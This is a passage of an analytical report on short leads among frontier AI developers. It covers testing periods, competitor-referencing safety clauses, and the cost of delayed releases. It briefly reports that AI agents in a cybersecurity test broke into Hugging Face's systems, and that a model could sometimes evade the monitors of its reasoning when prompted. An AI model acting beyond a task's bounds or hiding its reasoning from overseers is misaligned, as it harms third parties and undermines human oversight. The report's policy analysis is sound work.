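| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

From o1-mini onward, every test in the table took three weeks or less, well short of a seven-week lead. The table can't show a clear trend, because the evaluators were checking for different things. The 10 weeks for GPT-4o is also an estimate based on when testing began, and individual testers may have had less time.

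Under an EU code of practice for AI companies, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, of testing is appropriate for most serious risks. Four weeks is 57% of a seven-week lead, but testing shortens the lead only if it delays the model's release.

Very short testing periods can leave questions unanswered. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had early access to Claude Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that more time lets evaluators design tests for a particular model, fix faulty ones and run them again. They acknowledge that longer testing takes up the developer's staff time and can disrupt its release schedule.

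When developers release models often, each update may look too small to need a full test. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access might be enough for a minor update, with deeper access for large jumps in capability. But small updates add up, and OpenAI's six updates from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score by 11 points in total.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares a new model version with the last one that had a full assessment, so a series of small gains can eventually trigger another full assessment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies more on automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, with occasional slower, more detailed investigations.

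### Safety policies that refer to rivals

All three companies that have led the index have safety policies that take competitors into account.

Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it. In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

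When Google decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers "what capabilities and mitigations are available on other publicly available models". Google reasons that if similar models have few protections, releasing another probably adds little risk. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't promise to keep stronger protections than the less careful developer. For models that can automate AI research, Google leaves this comparison out when judging safeguards on their use, but can still consider it when judging security against theft.

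Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to the idea of using a lead for safety. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". "Highly capable" here means able to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, so first place on the ECI isn't enough to trigger the delay.

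Anthropic said in November that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, so this promise may now matter in practice. But a company can rarely have clear evidence that it is far ahead when rivals catch up within weeks, or within days, as they did with Claude Fable 5.2. If Anthropic's rivals are as close in automated research as they are on the index, the promise will seldom apply.

Anthropic has separately promised that if all of its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures, and delay its models until it can. Short leads don't weaken that promise, but it wouldn't apply if even one relevant competitor lacked strong measures.

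Short leads affect the OpenAI and Google clauses differently. A company that is alone in the lead can't point to a similar model with weaker protections, so if its lead lasts a year, it has to keep its safeguards for at least a year. If a rival catches up after seven weeks, the company may be able to argue for weaker safeguards much sooner.

But a model can trigger these clauses without ranking first if it is capable enough and poorly protected. In October, for example, the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored higher on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index than GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March. That score probably qualifies it as a high cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's framework, since OpenAI had put one of its own models in that category in February. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they download, so OpenAI may already have grounds to consider using its clause.

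OpenAI has so far moved in the other direction. It said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with every launch since February.

### Do short leads make companies hurry?

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of risk. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

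At the time, Anthropic was only 0.3 points behind the leader, OpenAI, in Epoch AI's July data. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It adds that this hasn't happened yet and that it would still strongly consider pausing in other situations.

The company that changed its safety policy says competition influenced the change, but that doesn't show that short leads in particular were the cause. A company a year behind might have felt the same pressure, or more.

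Testing times are weaker evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from spring 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Anthropic said outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was done on "fairly short notice". But a company's position on the index doesn't clearly predict how much time it allows for testing. OpenAI was in the lead before it released both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, yet METR had three weeks with GPT-5 and SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5.

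Some release dates also suggest that companies watch one another. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out about a day apart. Some of these dates could be coincidences, because there are so many releases.

### Is waiting cheap?

GPT-6 Astra is the best test so far of what a developer loses by delaying. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest risk level in its framework. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

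OpenAI also held back some training for two weeks after a separate incident, in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It then spent several weeks strengthening Astra's safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first notice.

OpenAI still took first place, so it lost at most 27 days in the lead because of the delay. If OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 Pro was better than Claude Fable 5, the company lost only about a day.

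The extra time probably helped. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cybersecurity safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though some of that improvement may have come from work OpenAI had already planned. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection by the systems that monitor its reasoning when testers told it to try, and was still investigating this when it released the model.

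Astra is a single case, and a favorable one, because it was good enough to lead even after the delay. A model only slightly better than its rivals might never have led. OpenAI has also been unusually good at regaining the lead, while Anthropic once took at least 21 months to do so.

Waiting four weeks before every release would set the company back more than a single delay would, but the setback wouldn't keep growing. If progress continues at 14 points a year, the company's released models would always score about one point lower than they could have, which is roughly half the typical gain from one leader to the next. The setback would be larger if progress sped up, or if the company also stopped training during the wait, because that could delay its next model as well.

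Delaying a public release also does nothing about risks inside the company, where staff may already be using the model. OpenAI addressed this for Astra by requiring an alignment evaluation before internal use.

### Can anyone slow down the field?

Short leads make it harder for one company to dominate through better technology alone. In the summer of 2026, for example, customers could choose between two almost equally capable models. But short model leads aren't proof of balanced competition, since OpenAI has held first place most of the time.

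Close competition also means no company can slow the field by itself. If the leader waits, another company soon offers customers a similar model. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore recommended building trust between teams and making agreements that let everyone take fewer risks.

A shared minimum testing period would be one such agreement. If every company delayed each release by four weeks for testing, releases would keep the same order and spacing, so no company would lose its lead by being careful.
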